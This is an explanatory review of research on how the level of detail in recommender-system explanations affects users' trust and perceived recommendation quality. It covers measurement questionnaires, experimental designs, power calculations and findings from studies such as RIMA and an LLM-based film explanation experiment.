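# How the Amount of Explanation Affects Trust and Perceived Quality in Recommender Systems

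## What does it mean for a recommender to explain more or less?

A recommender system is software that picks out the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to look through. Shops and streaming services use recommenders, and so do some tools that find papers for researchers. Most work in one of two ways. A content-based recommender compares each item's features with a record of the user's tastes. A collaborative-filtering recommender finds people with a similar history and recommends what they liked.

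Many recommenders also show an explanation beside an item, which is information meant to make clear why the item is there or whether it would suit the user. Explanations existed before recommenders did. Early expert systems, which gave advice by applying hand-written rules, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but people without training often couldn't follow it. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) reviewed 217 studies of explanations in recommenders and other advice-giving software, and noted no clear consensus among researchers on what a good explanation is. Part of the difficulty is that "more explanation" can mean several things.

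### Input, process and output

*Input or Output* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by the part of the system they explain. An input explanation shows the user profile, which is what the system has assumed about the person's interests. A user who sees the profile can spot a wrong assumption and, if the interface allows it, correct it. Few researchers had studied input explanations by 2021.

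A process explanation explains the algorithm. For example, the friend recommender SmallWorlds drew a five-layer network connecting the user to the people it suggested. Some process explanations are purely procedural, meaning they describe how the system computes its results but leave out the data behind each result.

An output explanation gives a reason for recommending a particular item without explaining how the algorithm works. For example, a shop might tell a customer that similar customers also liked a product. Most people have seen this kind of explanation because online shops have used it for years.

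### How an explanation grows

The level of detail is the amount of information an explanation shows the user, including words, numbers and charts. It does not depend on whether the information is true.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two examples. If a system runs on a neural network but its designers explain it as a decision tree, a simple sequence of yes-or-no tests, the explanation loses soundness because it describes a different model. An explanation that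 lists only the ten most important of the 10,000 features a model weighs is accurate but badly incomplete.

A designer can change any of these without changing the others. Ten pages of charts about a simplified stand-in model are detailed but unsound, while a one-line explanation can be perfectly sound. A designer can also make an explanation more complete without making it longer, by replacing three sentences about one step of the algorithm with one sentence about each of three steps. Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in their 2013 experiment on a music recommender, where one group of participants got explanations with high soundness and low completeness and another got the reverse.

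Most designers move everything at once. Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022), in *Is More Always Better?*, built three levels of explanation for RIMA, a system that infers researchers' interests from their publications and recommends tweets to match:

- The basic level marks which of the user's interests a tweet contains and shows a similarity score. The designers rate it low in soundness and medium in completeness.
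- The intermediate level is a grid of similarity scores between each interest and each keyword in the tweet. Soundness rises to medium and completeness stays where it was.
- The advanced level walks through the algorithm step by step, and aims for high soundness and high completeness.

This design makes sense for an interface but is less suited to studying the effect of detail, because the advanced level is longer, more technical and more truthful than the basic level, and it explains the algorithm rather than the tweet. If users trusted it less, any of these differences could be the reason.

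### One film at four levels

An invented example shows what each step up in explanation can add. Dana uses a small film service that scores every film from 0 to 3 on three features: heist plot, dry humour and romance. Her profile is the average of the scores for each feature across the films she has finished. One of her two finished films scored 3, 2 and 0 and the other scored 1, 2 and 2, so her profile is 2, 2 and 1.

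The service now considers a film called *The Salt Harbour*, which scores 2, 1 and 2. It compares the film with her profile by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists (the length being the square root of the sum of the squares, which here is 3 for both):

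(2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

The service recommends any unseen film that scores above 0.80, so it shows Dana *The Salt Harbour*. RIMA works the same way, but with far longer lists and a cut-off of 40%.

| Level | What Dana sees | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No reason | Title and poster, under "Recommended for you" | Nothing beyond the recommendation itself |
| 2. Short reason | "Because you like heist films" | A reason for this item; true, but it covers one feature of three |
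| 3. Detailed match | Her profile beside the film's scores, and "89% match" | The input, and the two missing features; still nothing on where 89% comes from |
| 4. Full calculation | All of the above, plus the two finished films, the formula and the cut-off | The process; for a system this small, the explanation is now sound and complete |

Level 3 might puzzle Dana, since she doesn't care for romance and her profile gives it a 1. Level 4 shows that the point came from the second film, which she finished only because a friend had chosen it. Without that film, her profile would be 3, 2 and 0, the match would fall to about 0.74, and the service would not have suggested *The Salt Harbour*. The full calculation therefore exposes the mistaken assumption that people like whatever they finish. Dana will probably trust the service less after this, and she'll be right to. Another user would have stopped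 reading at the first square root and missed the problem.

Some explanations don't fit on this ladder. "Because viewers like you enjoyed it" is about as long as the level 2 reason, but it is false because the service never looked at other viewers. "We compare the films you have finished with our catalogue and show the closest matches" is true and describes the process, but it contains none of Dana's data. Whether it explains more or less than level 3 depends on what you count.

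### Disclosed and felt transparency

Objective transparency is how much a system discloses about how it actually works, while perceived transparency is how well users feel they understand why it recommended something. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023), in *Justification vs. Transparency*, also report an intermediate step from earlier work on advice-giving systems, which is whether users notice that the information is available.

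Perceived transparency can be high even when objective transparency is close to zero. Researchers call an explanation a justification when it gives a plausible reason for a recommendation but does not necessarily follow the algorithm. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim, 2023) describes a film recommender that explained its choices through descriptive tags, although its algorithm had computed them from ratings. Users still found the explanations helpful. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites earlier findings indicating that just knowing an explanation is available can give people a sense of transparency and trust.

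Objective and perceived transparency can also move in opposite directions. Guesmi and colleagues assumed in their 2021 study that more detail raises objective transparency but may lower perceived transparency among users who lack the background to follow it. Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency*, go further and argue that a system is transparent only once its users can understand the information and weigh it against their own goals. This is a fair warning to designers, but it seems too strong as a definition because it would leave no word for honest disclosure that nobody understands.

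### Seven aims that can collide

How much a system should explain depends on what the explanation is for. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven possible aims, and Halimeh and colleagues still work from the same list in 2026:

- **Transparency:** show how the system works.
- **Scrutability:** let users tell the system it has something wrong.
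- **Trust:** raise users' confidence in the system.
- **Effectiveness:** help users judge correctly whether they will like an item.
- **Persuasiveness:** make users want the item.
- **Efficiency:** help users decide faster.
- **Satisfaction:** make the system easier or more pleasant to use.

Persuasiveness and effectiveness are the two goals of explanation most likely to conflict. Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness by having people rate an item from its explanation, try it, and rate it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. If Dana gives *The Salt Harbour* five stars after reading "Because you like heist films" and three after watching it, the explanation was persuasive but not effective.

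Explanations that mention many features are less efficient because they take longer to read. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence users have in the workings they are shown, as happened with Dana at level 4. Explanations can also affect satisfaction and effectiveness differently. In Tintarev and Masthoff's studies with films and cameras, tailoring explanations to each user's favourite features made them less effective at helping people choose, contrary to what the researchers expected, though it may have made users more satisfied.

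In a study by Halimeh and colleagues, 529 participants chose instant coffee or hotels from recommendations that already matched their stated preferences. Adding plain sustainability information to the explanations improved people's opinion of the explanations but left their choices essentially unchanged. When the researchers presented the same information through framing, or through a reference to what other people choose, the share of sustainable choices rose to 69% and 67%, respectively. All three versions gave the same facts, so the amount of information disclosed can't explain the differences among them.

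### Trust, quality and two kinds of calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the agent influence this attitude, which in turn influences whether the person relies on the agent. Researchers who study recommenders often ask users about their trusting beliefs, which are the beliefs that a system is competent, benevolent (it acts in the user's interest) and honest. These beliefs don't have to change together. Dana could read the full calculation and conclude that the service is clumsy, but think it more honest for having shown her.

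Perceived recommendation quality is the user's rating of how good or fitting the recommended items are. It differs from measured accuracy, which researchers get by checking a system's predictions against what users liked or chose. Adding an explanation to a finished list of films cannot change the list's accuracy, but it may well change what people think of the films. *From latent factors to language* (2025) tested for this by comparing film recommendation ratings from one group that saw no explanations with ratings from three groups that did. Questionnaires in this field usually measure perceived quality in a similar way, by asking users to score a few statements.

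Confusingly, writers use "calibrating" in two senses. One is fitting the amount of explanation to the user. In *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023) object to systems that give everyone the same level of detail. They propose on-demand explanations, which users can open and then expand if they want more. Designers can judge whether this kind of calibration works largely by asking users whether they got what they wanted.

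The other job is to match the user's trust to the system's merit, which is called "trust calibration". Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Asking users how they feel is not enough to tell whether their trust is well calibrated, because that also depends on how good the system is.

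A recommender can give a user the amount of explanation she likes without giving her enough to judge its suggestions. Suppose Dana likes short explanations, never opens the detailed ones, and is happy with "Because you like heist films". She trusts suggestions that are based partly on a film she watched only for a friend's sake, and she can't find that out from explanations this short.

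## How is perceived recommendation quality measured?

Researchers mostly measure perceived recommendation quality with questionnaires. People use a recommender and rate how far they agree with statements such as "The recommended items fitted my preference", and their answers are combined into a score. Most measures of trust work the same way. The wording of the statements matters a lot, because someone can enjoy an explanation, dislike the recommended film, and have no view on whether the service is honest.

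### The main questionnaires

*A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (Pu, Chen and Hu) introduced ResQue, a popular questionnaire with 32 questions about 15 constructs. A construct is something, such as satisfaction, that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from people's answers. ResQue covers the qualities of the recommended items, beliefs about the system, attitudes such as trust, and the intention to use the system again or buy something. A short form has one question per construct. *CRS-Que* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built on ResQue to evaluate recommenders that converse with the user.

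*Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) has more statements on perceived quality itself, including negative ones such as "The system recommended too many bad items". *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Benbasat, 2004) measures trusting beliefs with 11 statements about a "virtual advisor" that helped 120 students choose digital cameras. Five are about competence, three about benevolence and three about integrity, which here means honesty and keeping promises.

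| What it measures | Sample statement | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | "The items recommended to me matched my interests." | Pu and colleagues |
| Perceived transparency | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." | Pu and colleagues |
| Trust and confidence | "The recommender can be trusted." | Pu and colleagues |
| Perceived recommendation quality | "The recommended items were well-chosen." | Knijnenburg and colleagues |
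| Competence | "This virtual advisor has good knowledge about digital cameras." | Wang and Benbasat |
| Benevolence | "This virtual advisor puts my interest first." | Wang and Benbasat |
| Integrity | "This virtual advisor is honest." | Wang and Benbasat |

Scoring the three trusting beliefs separately is useful because they don't have to change together. Students' ratings of the camera advisor's competence had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings of its benevolence, but only 0.34 with their ratings of its integrity. *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* also separates trusting beliefs from a person's general disposition to trust and from trusting intentions. Asking people whether they would follow a recommender's advice measures an intention, and they might follow the advice of a system they think is mediocre if they have nothing better.

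To test ResQue, Pu and colleagues had 239 people in Europe and Asia rate a recommender of their choice, most often Amazon's. They then estimated how strongly each construct predicted the next, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Agreeing that the recommender explains its choices predicted perceived transparency with a strength of 0.22, and transparency predicted trust with a strength of 0.14, so the whole route from explanation to trust has a strength of about 0.03 (0.22 × 0.14). The route from perceived accuracy through usefulness to trust has a strength of about 0.39 (0.57 × 0.69).

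In this survey, people's trust in a site was much more strongly correlated with how good they found its suggestions than with how they rated its explanations. But the survey didn't vary the explanations. People rated sites they already used, and someone who likes Amazon may rate everything about it highly. A designer therefore can't use these figures to predict what would happen if Amazon explained more.

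Pu and colleagues also report that perceived and measured accuracy correlated strongly in their earlier studies, so asking users about accuracy can be an easier substitute for measuring it. This substitute doesn't work for studying explanations, because they can change users' answers without changing the accuracy of the recommendations.

### From a feature to satisfaction

Knijnenburg and colleagues provide a framework for explaining how changes to a recommender system affect its users. Objective features of the system, such as its algorithm or the way it presents recommendations, affect what users perceive, including the quality of the recommendations. These perceptions affect users' experience, such as their satisfaction with the system or the chosen item, and experience and behavior influence each other. Personal traits and the situation can also influence this process at several points.

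The statistical method for testing such a chain is structural equation modeling, which estimates the constructs and the links between them together. An illustration in the paper's appendix compares new algorithms with a baseline. In simplified form, for one new algorithm, it comes down to two equations:

Q = a × A + error

S = b × Q + c × A + error

Here A is 1 for people who got the new algorithm and 0 for everyone else, Q is perceived quality, and S is satisfaction, with Q and S measured in standard deviations. In the illustration, a is 0.50 and b is 0.60, so the new algorithm raises satisfaction by 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 standard deviations through perceived quality. The number c is the algorithm's effect on satisfaction through anything else. If c is indistinguishable from zero, researchers say perceived quality fully mediates the effect, meaning that it accounts for all of it.

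In an experiment on explanations, A could stand for a longer explanation. If a were near zero and c were large, users would be happier with the system without thinking any better of the films, perhaps because they enjoyed the charts. A study that measured only satisfaction couldn't distinguish this from a change in perceived quality.

Perceived recommendation quality (Q) is calculated from people's answers to several statements. Knijnenburg and colleagues typically write at least seven statements for each construct, some positive and some negative, and drop those whose answers don't correlate with the rest. Sometimes they change the constructs too. In one of their trials, they meant to measure fun separately from the system's effectiveness, but people didn't distinguish between the two in their answers, so the researchers merged them.

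In a pilot with 43 people, 18 received personalized video clips and 25 received random ones. The personalized clips scored higher on perceived quality. Perceived quality, in turn, predicted satisfaction with the chosen clips and the perceived effectiveness of the system.

The weak point is the link from perceived quality to satisfaction. Random assignment guarantees that the new version comes before people's opinions of it, so any effect must run from the version to perceived quality. But Knijnenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the data fit equally well whether perceived quality raises satisfaction or satisfaction raises perceived quality, and they choose the direction on theoretical grounds. With explanations, satisfaction raising perceived quality seems quite plausible, because someone pleased by a clear explanation may rate the films generously. Wang and Benbasat raise the related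 problem that answers may correlate partly because people give them all in one sitting on one form.

Pu and colleagues object that Knijnenburg's group developed its constructs over six separate studies and never validated them all together. Knijnenburg and colleagues reply that ResQue does not model how a system's objective features affect any of the constructs it measures. The second criticism seems more serious for a question about explanations, because the explanation is the feature under study.

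### Changing only the explanation

Suppose the film service from the earlier example wants to know how much to explain. It could show several hundred people the same title and poster for *The Salt Harbour* and randomly give each person the short reason, the detailed match or the full calculation. If the groups' average ratings of the film differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation must have caused the difference.

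This gets harder when everyone receives personal recommendations, because some lists will be better than others. With enough people, random assignment makes the lists about equally good across groups. The service also has to finalize each list before showing the explanation. If the full calculation let Dana remove the film she watched for a friend, her recommendations would improve, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of explaining more from that of recommending better films.

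Researchers need a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed the difference between versions. They can ask people to rate a statement such as ResQue's "The recommender explains why the products are recommended to me", or quiz them on what the explanation contained. Without a check, a study that finds no effect is hard to interpret, because people may have read the longer explanation and not cared, or may never have looked at it. Knijnenburg and colleagues likewise distinguish between perception (whether people noticed the feature) and evaluation (whether it mattered to them).

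Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, screened their participants carefully. They tested six versions of hotel explanations, combining two degrees of interactivity with three formats (text, table or bar chart), and each participant used one version. The questionnaire included attention checks and questions about the system's content, and the researchers checked the logs to see who had actually used the system. They kept 170 of the 197 participants.

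Dropping participants who skip the explanation can also bias the results. If a long explanation bores a third of its readers into skipping it, and the researchers drop those readers, the remaining group consists of people who like long explanations. It is safer to report the results first for everyone assigned to each version, and then for only those who paid attention.

### One version per person or all of them

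In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version, while in a within-subjects design, each participant sees them all. RecSysWiki's *Quantitative user experiments or field trials* recommends within-subjects designs for reducing the number of participants. Some people give everything a 4 and others rarely go above 3, but researchers can remove the effect of these habits by comparing each person's ratings of the different versions.

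However, seeing one version then affects how people rate the next, because they get tired or bored, or learn how the system works. In the RIMA experiment (the tweet recommender), Guesmi and colleagues had 31 people rate six explanations on the same questions, and the questionnaire took 48 minutes on average. In later sessions of a 20-day trial by Knijnenburg and colleagues, participants watched for longer and rated fewer clips. Randomizing the order, as Guesmi and colleagues did, spreads these effects evenly over the versions.

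Randomizing does less to reduce contrast effects, where people judge a version against the ones they have just seen. Dana may be satisfied with "Because you like heist films" until she sees the full calculation, and then find the short reason thin. She also remembers the formula, so the short reason is no longer the only information she has. Her ratings then show which version she prefers when she can compare them, whereas most users of a real service see only one. Knijnenburg and colleagues make a similar objection to experiments that give one user several algorithms at once.

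The problem is worse for trust, because trust is an attitude to the whole service and people can't easily forget what they learned about it five minutes ago. One solution is to vary some things within people and others between them. In their 20-day trial, Knijnenburg and colleagues switched each person's algorithm after every session but never changed what that person was told, if anything, about how their data was used. Participants told that the system used their ratings to improve its recommendations worried more about privacy than those told nothing, but surprisingly, those told that it used all their behavior did not.

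Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to run a within-subjects study and separately analyze people's responses to the first version they saw. If those results agree with the full results, the contrast between versions probably isn't causing them.

### What people do

Questionnaires record only what people are willing and able to report, so many researchers also record behavior. The most obvious measure is whether people accept the recommended item. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that acceptance usually measures persuasion, since people accept items before they know whether they like them. They make an exception for items people already know, such as colleagues whom a social network suggests adding.

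When explanations are shown on demand, researchers can count how often people open them. A high count shows that people wanted more information, but the reason could be either curiosity or suspicion. Task time is also ambiguous, and Pu and colleagues argue against using it to measure ease of use because people on an attractive site spend time looking at other things. An eye tracker, which records where someone looks and for how long, can show whether anyone read the third line of an explanation, but a long look may mean either interest or confusion.

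In their pilot, Knijnenburg and colleagues found that people who clicked fewer clips and watched for less time overall rated the system as more effective. People with personalized recommendations also watched more clips to the end, so the lower total reflected less browsing. Total viewing time alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of perceived effectiveness. In the same pilot, people's stated willingness to give feedback was not correlated with how many clips they rated, but the two were correlated in the later trial.

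People can also misjudge how an explanation affects them. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, compared six styles of film explanation and received 147 responses. Participants judged "This movie is similar to movies you watched before" the most efficient, effective and persuasive. But they took an average of 5.99 seconds to rate a film after reading it, compared with 4.78 seconds for a plain average rating, and two of the other styles were also quicker. It didn't seem to persuade them either, since they rated films 0.18 points lower from this explanation than after seeing the full details. The styles didn't differ significantly in this shift, so the evidence that participants misjudged the explanation comes mainly from the timing.

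In a live A/B test, a company randomly shows different versions to real visitors and compares what they do. Slides from ACM RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, list clicks and purchases as the kind of data these tests collect, and list perceptions separately, as data that requires surveys. An A/B test can include far more people than a laboratory study, and they spend their own money. But if a longer explanation increases sales, the company still won't know whether customers thought the products were better or just found them harder to refuse. A short survey of a random sample from both groups would help.

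### Testing for a peak in the middle

If trust is highest at a middle amount of explanation, it must rise from little explanation to some and fall from some to a lot. A study needs at least three levels of explanation to test this, because two levels can show only that one amount produced more trust than the other.

Many researchers look for such a peak by fitting a quadratic curve and checking whether the squared term is significant. Simonsohn (2017) shows in *Two-lines* that this test can falsely indicate a peak, because a relationship that rises steeply and then levels off will also produce a significant squared term. Suppose average trust is 3.0 with a short explanation, 3.6 with a medium one and 3.7 with a long one. The only quadratic curve through these points peaks about 70% of the way from medium to long and then turns down, even though trust never fell in the data. With enough participants,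 the squared term will be significant simply because the second increase (0.1) was smaller than the first (0.6).

Simonsohn's two-lines test estimates one average slope for low values and another for high values. The result is evidence of a peak only if the first slope is positive, the second is negative, and each is significant on its own. With exactly three levels, the same logic reduces to two comparisons, medium against short and medium against long.

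If the amount of explanation takes many values, such as a word count, researchers also have to decide where the first line ends and the second begins. Simonsohn's procedure chooses a breakpoint that gives the weaker line more statistical power. The lines don't have to meet, because they are used to estimate average slopes, not to draw the true curve. The test should use robust standard errors, which allow for answers that vary more in one part of the range than another.

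The choice of statistical test can change a study's conclusion, as a recent example from outside recommender research shows. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalyzed a survey that compared how much 188 workers used AI with how creative their supervisors rated them. The original paper used a quadratic regression and reported that creativity peaked at moderate use, but the two-lines test found no significant peak (p = .81). Many of the workers used AI very little, and among them creativity rose steeply with use. That rise bent the fitted curve so strongly that it came down at high use, where there was little data to constrain it.

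Even a good test can only detect a peak in trust within the range of explanation lengths it covers. If trust is still rising at the longest explanation in the study, a longer one might lower it.

### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on the size of the difference a study should detect, how much people vary, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two separate groups, a standard approximation is:

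people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

In the RIMA data, trust on a five-point scale averaged 3.44 for the basic explanation of a recommended tweet, 3.72 for the intermediate one and 3.66 for the advanced one, with standard deviations of around 0.85. A between-subjects study would need 2 × 7.84 × 0.7225 / 0.0784, or about 145 people per group, to detect the 0.28 rise from basic to intermediate. It would need about 3,150 per group to detect the 0.06 fall from intermediate to advanced.

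It is better to plan a study around the smallest difference that would change a design decision, for example 0.25 points in each direction. Few researchers would care about a fall of 0.06, and estimates from 31 people are too rough to plan around. Detecting a peak requires both comparisons to succeed, and with 80% power for each, the chance of that is about 69%. Raising the power of each to 90% (by replacing 0.84 with 1.28) increases the chance to about 83%.

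A within-subjects study needs fewer people. The total is the number per group multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between one person's ratings of different versions. The table uses an assumed r of 0.6.

| Goal | Between-subjects, three groups | Within-subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise of 0.28 (80% power) | about 435 people | about 58 |
| Detect a fall of 0.06 (80% power) | about 9,450 | about 1,260 |
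| Detect a rise and a fall of 0.25 (90% power each) | about 730 | about 98 |

Under the same assumptions, a within-subjects study of 31 people has 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 points or more, so finding no fall in trust would be very weak evidence that trust doesn't fall.

### Recurrent flaws

Small samples are one of several recurring problems in this literature. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers containing 158 user studies of recommender explanations. The studies evaluated explanations in such different ways that the reviewers couldn't combine the results statistically. Researchers also used different names for the same effect, so the reviewers often had to check which questions participants had answered. For example, researchers who claimed to measure scrutability had asked participants whether they felt in control.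 The reviewers also found that participants often weren't typical of recommender users.

Many studies also change the kind of information along with its amount, as the RIMA study did. Its intermediate explanation showed the user's own interests, while its advanced explanation used a worked example that was the same for every tweet. Some of the advanced text was also too small to read. To isolate the effect of amount, a designer could add more of the same kind of information, for instance by naming one, two or three features that a film shares with the user's profile.

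Single-question scales are another weakness. Even the long form of ResQue has only one question each for perceived accuracy, explanation and transparency, and Guesmi and colleagues used one question for each trusting belief. Answers to a single question are noisy, partly because people may misread it or interpret a word differently. Wang and Benbasat's five competence questions together had a reliability of 0.85 (1 would mean no noise). By the standard formula, one such question alone would have a reliability of about 0.53, and a study using it would need about 1.6 times as many people to detect the same effect. Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Guesmi and colleagues tested three effects on each of seven outcomes. With 21 tests at the 5% level, about one will be significant by chance even if there are no real effects.

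The most important flaw in measuring perceived recommendation quality is asking people to rate the explanation instead of the recommendation. In the RIMA study, every statement about the individual explanations began with "This explanation", as in "This explanation is convincing." Participants rated whether the recommended tweets were interesting only once, for the whole system, after seeing all the explanations. Their average answer was 3.06 out of 5, which can't show whether any level of detail made the tweets seem better or worse.

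## Is some explanation better than none?

The simplest experiment with these measures compares recommendations with and without explanations. Researchers have run such comparisons since at least 2000. A good explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation, but its effect on trust is less reliable, and some explanations have produced worse results than no explanation.

### The early experiments

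Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) tested 21 explanations for a film recommendation by asking people how likely they were to see the film. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) summarize the results in *The effects of transparency on trust …*. The most convincing explanation was a histogram (a simple bar chart) of other users' ratings. People also responded well to information about the system's past performance, or about similar films they had rated. But some explanations, such as those based on correlations, were hard to understand, and poorly designed ones made people less willing to accept the recommendation. The experiment measured persuasion, so it can't show whether people trusted the recommender more.

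Cramer and colleagues also describe two early studies. Sinha and Swearingen (2002) compared five music recommenders and found that people liked recommendations more and felt more confident in them when they understood them better. McNee and colleagues (2003) added a confidence rating to a film recommender to show which suggestions were riskier. Users were more satisfied overall, but experienced users became less satisfied after learning about the rating.

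Cramer and colleagues had 60 people use an art recommender that learned their tastes from their ratings of other artworks. Each person used one of three versions. The first gave no explanation, the second explained why it recommended each artwork, and the third showed how certain it was that the person would be interested. The researchers expected the more transparent versions to increase acceptance, trust and perceived competence.

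In Cramer and colleagues' study of an art recommender, people who saw the reasons for recommendations accepted more of them but didn't trust the system more. Showing how certain the system was affected neither acceptance nor trust. Cramer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to depend on the system even though it might make mistakes. Someone can accept a painting because the reason for it sounds right and still not want to depend on the system.

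However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect on trust. If the groups were equal in size, each had 20 people. By the formula in the previous section, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for a few lines of text. The stakes were also low. Cramer and colleagues point out that a bad art recommendation makes a museum visit less entertaining, while a bad recommendation in a shop can cost the customer money.

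An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual users' trust. Suppose a recommender works well for half its users and badly for the rest. If an explanation raises trust by half a point in the first group and lowers it by the same amount in the second, both groups judge the system more accurately, but average trust stays the same. *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008) found that people's views of the system's competence were related to how well it actually worked for them only if they saw the reasons for its recommendations.

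### Different explanations, different beliefs

Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, found that explanations increased trust. They built a recommender that asked shoppers about their needs and suggested a digital camera, and tested three types of explanation in a laboratory experiment. The table shows which trusting beliefs each type strengthened.

| Explanation | What it told the shopper | Beliefs it strengthened |
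|---|---|---|
| How | The reasoning that led from the shopper's needs to the recommended camera | Competence and benevolence |
| Why | The purpose of the recommender's questions, and the justification for its final choice | Benevolence |
| Trade-off | What the shopper would give up to get a feature, such as a higher price for more zoom | Integrity |

These results make sense. People can judge a system's competence only after seeing some of its reasoning, and a shop assistant who mentions that the better zoom costs more seems more honest than one who doesn't.

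The results also suggest one reason why studies of trust disagree. If an explanation raises perceived integrity by 0.3 points and leaves perceived competence and benevolence unchanged, a score that averages the three beliefs will rise by only 0.1, and a small study will probably miss it. Designers may also need different explanations to convince shoppers that a recommender is honest than to convince them that it is competent.

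Wang and Benbasat studied only initial trust, before people had used a camera they chose on the system's advice, and a disappointing camera could quickly undo the gain. They also attribute the stronger beliefs to people's use of the explanations, so a "How we chose this" link that few customers open is unlikely to bring a shop the same benefit.

### Perceived transparency in two real shops

*Recommendation quality, transparency, and website quality for trust-building in recommendation agents* (Nilashi, Jannach and colleagues, 2016) studied commercial sites instead of building a recommender. The researchers asked 150 graduate students at a Malaysian university to browse books on Amazon and digital cameras on Lazada, a shopping site popular in Southeast Asia. The students spent about 90 minutes on the two sites and put items in the basket without buying them. They then rated 48 statements on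 a five-point scale.

The researchers used these ratings to estimate how strongly three perceptions predicted trust in the recommender, each with the other two held constant:

| Perception | Amazon | Lazada |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Recommendation quality | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| General website quality | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Nilashi and colleagues conclude that transparency is as important for trust as recommendation quality. This is a fair reading of their figures, since the 0.10 gap between the two effects is small enough to be chance. But they also claim a "dominating role" for perceived transparency, which the figures don't support. One passage gives its effect on trust as 0.819 for Amazon and 0.702 for Lazada, but in their results these numbers are for the link from explanations to perceived transparency.

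Multiplying the two links for Amazon gives a path from explanations to trust with a strength of about 0.33 (0.82 × 0.40), compared with only about 0.03 in the survey by Pu and colleagues. The wording of the statements could account for much of the difference. Two of the three statements about transparency in the later survey are about whether the site's "explanation facilities" improve people's decisions or make them more likely to accept recommendations. Anyone who likes the explanations will probably agree with both. One of the trust statements, "I am confident I will like the items recommended to me", sounds more like a judgment of recommendation quality. Questions this similar make it hard to tell the constructs apart, and answers about transparency and trust on Lazada had a correlation of 0.85.

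Even with clearer questions, this survey couldn't show whether more explanation increases trust, because it didn't vary the explanations either. People who already trust a shop may feel that they understand its suggestions without examining them, and more than 90% of the students had used Amazon for over three years.

The comparison between the shops is another reason for caution. At the time, some Amazon items had a "Why recommended" link to an explanation based on the customer's earlier purchases or views. Lazada had only labels such as "Frequently bought together", along with customer ratings and reviews. Yet perceived transparency predicted trust about equally well on both sites. Nilashi and colleagues suggest that Lazada's camera recommendations were easy to understand because they were similar, popular items from one category. If so, people can find a recommender transparent because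 its choices are obvious, and a longer explanation might add nothing.

### One hundred words that helped and one hundred that didn't

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with 759 people in the United States. Participants first marked which of ten popular films they had seen. For each film they marked, GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, then recommended another based on it. If they had already seen the recommended film, the system added it to their history and tried another, up to four times.

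The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first received recommendations with no explanation. The second received generic explanations, which only described the recommended film. The third received contextualized explanations, which connected the film to ones the participant had seen. For example, a contextualized explanation of *Interstellar* compared it to *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Both kinds of explanation had a limit of 100 words and covered about three features, such as the plot, the cast or the director.

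Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on nine questions. Feng and colleagues combined eight of these into three scores. "Cognitive needs" is the average for transparency, trust and scrutability. "Affective needs" covers persuasiveness and satisfaction, and "utilitarian needs" covers effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness. The ninth question asked how willing people were to watch the film.

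| Outcome | No explanation | Generic | Contextualized | Adjusted effect, generic | Adjusted effect, contextualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | +0.01 | +0.42* |
| Affective needs | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| Utilitarian needs | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | −0.23 | +0.28* |

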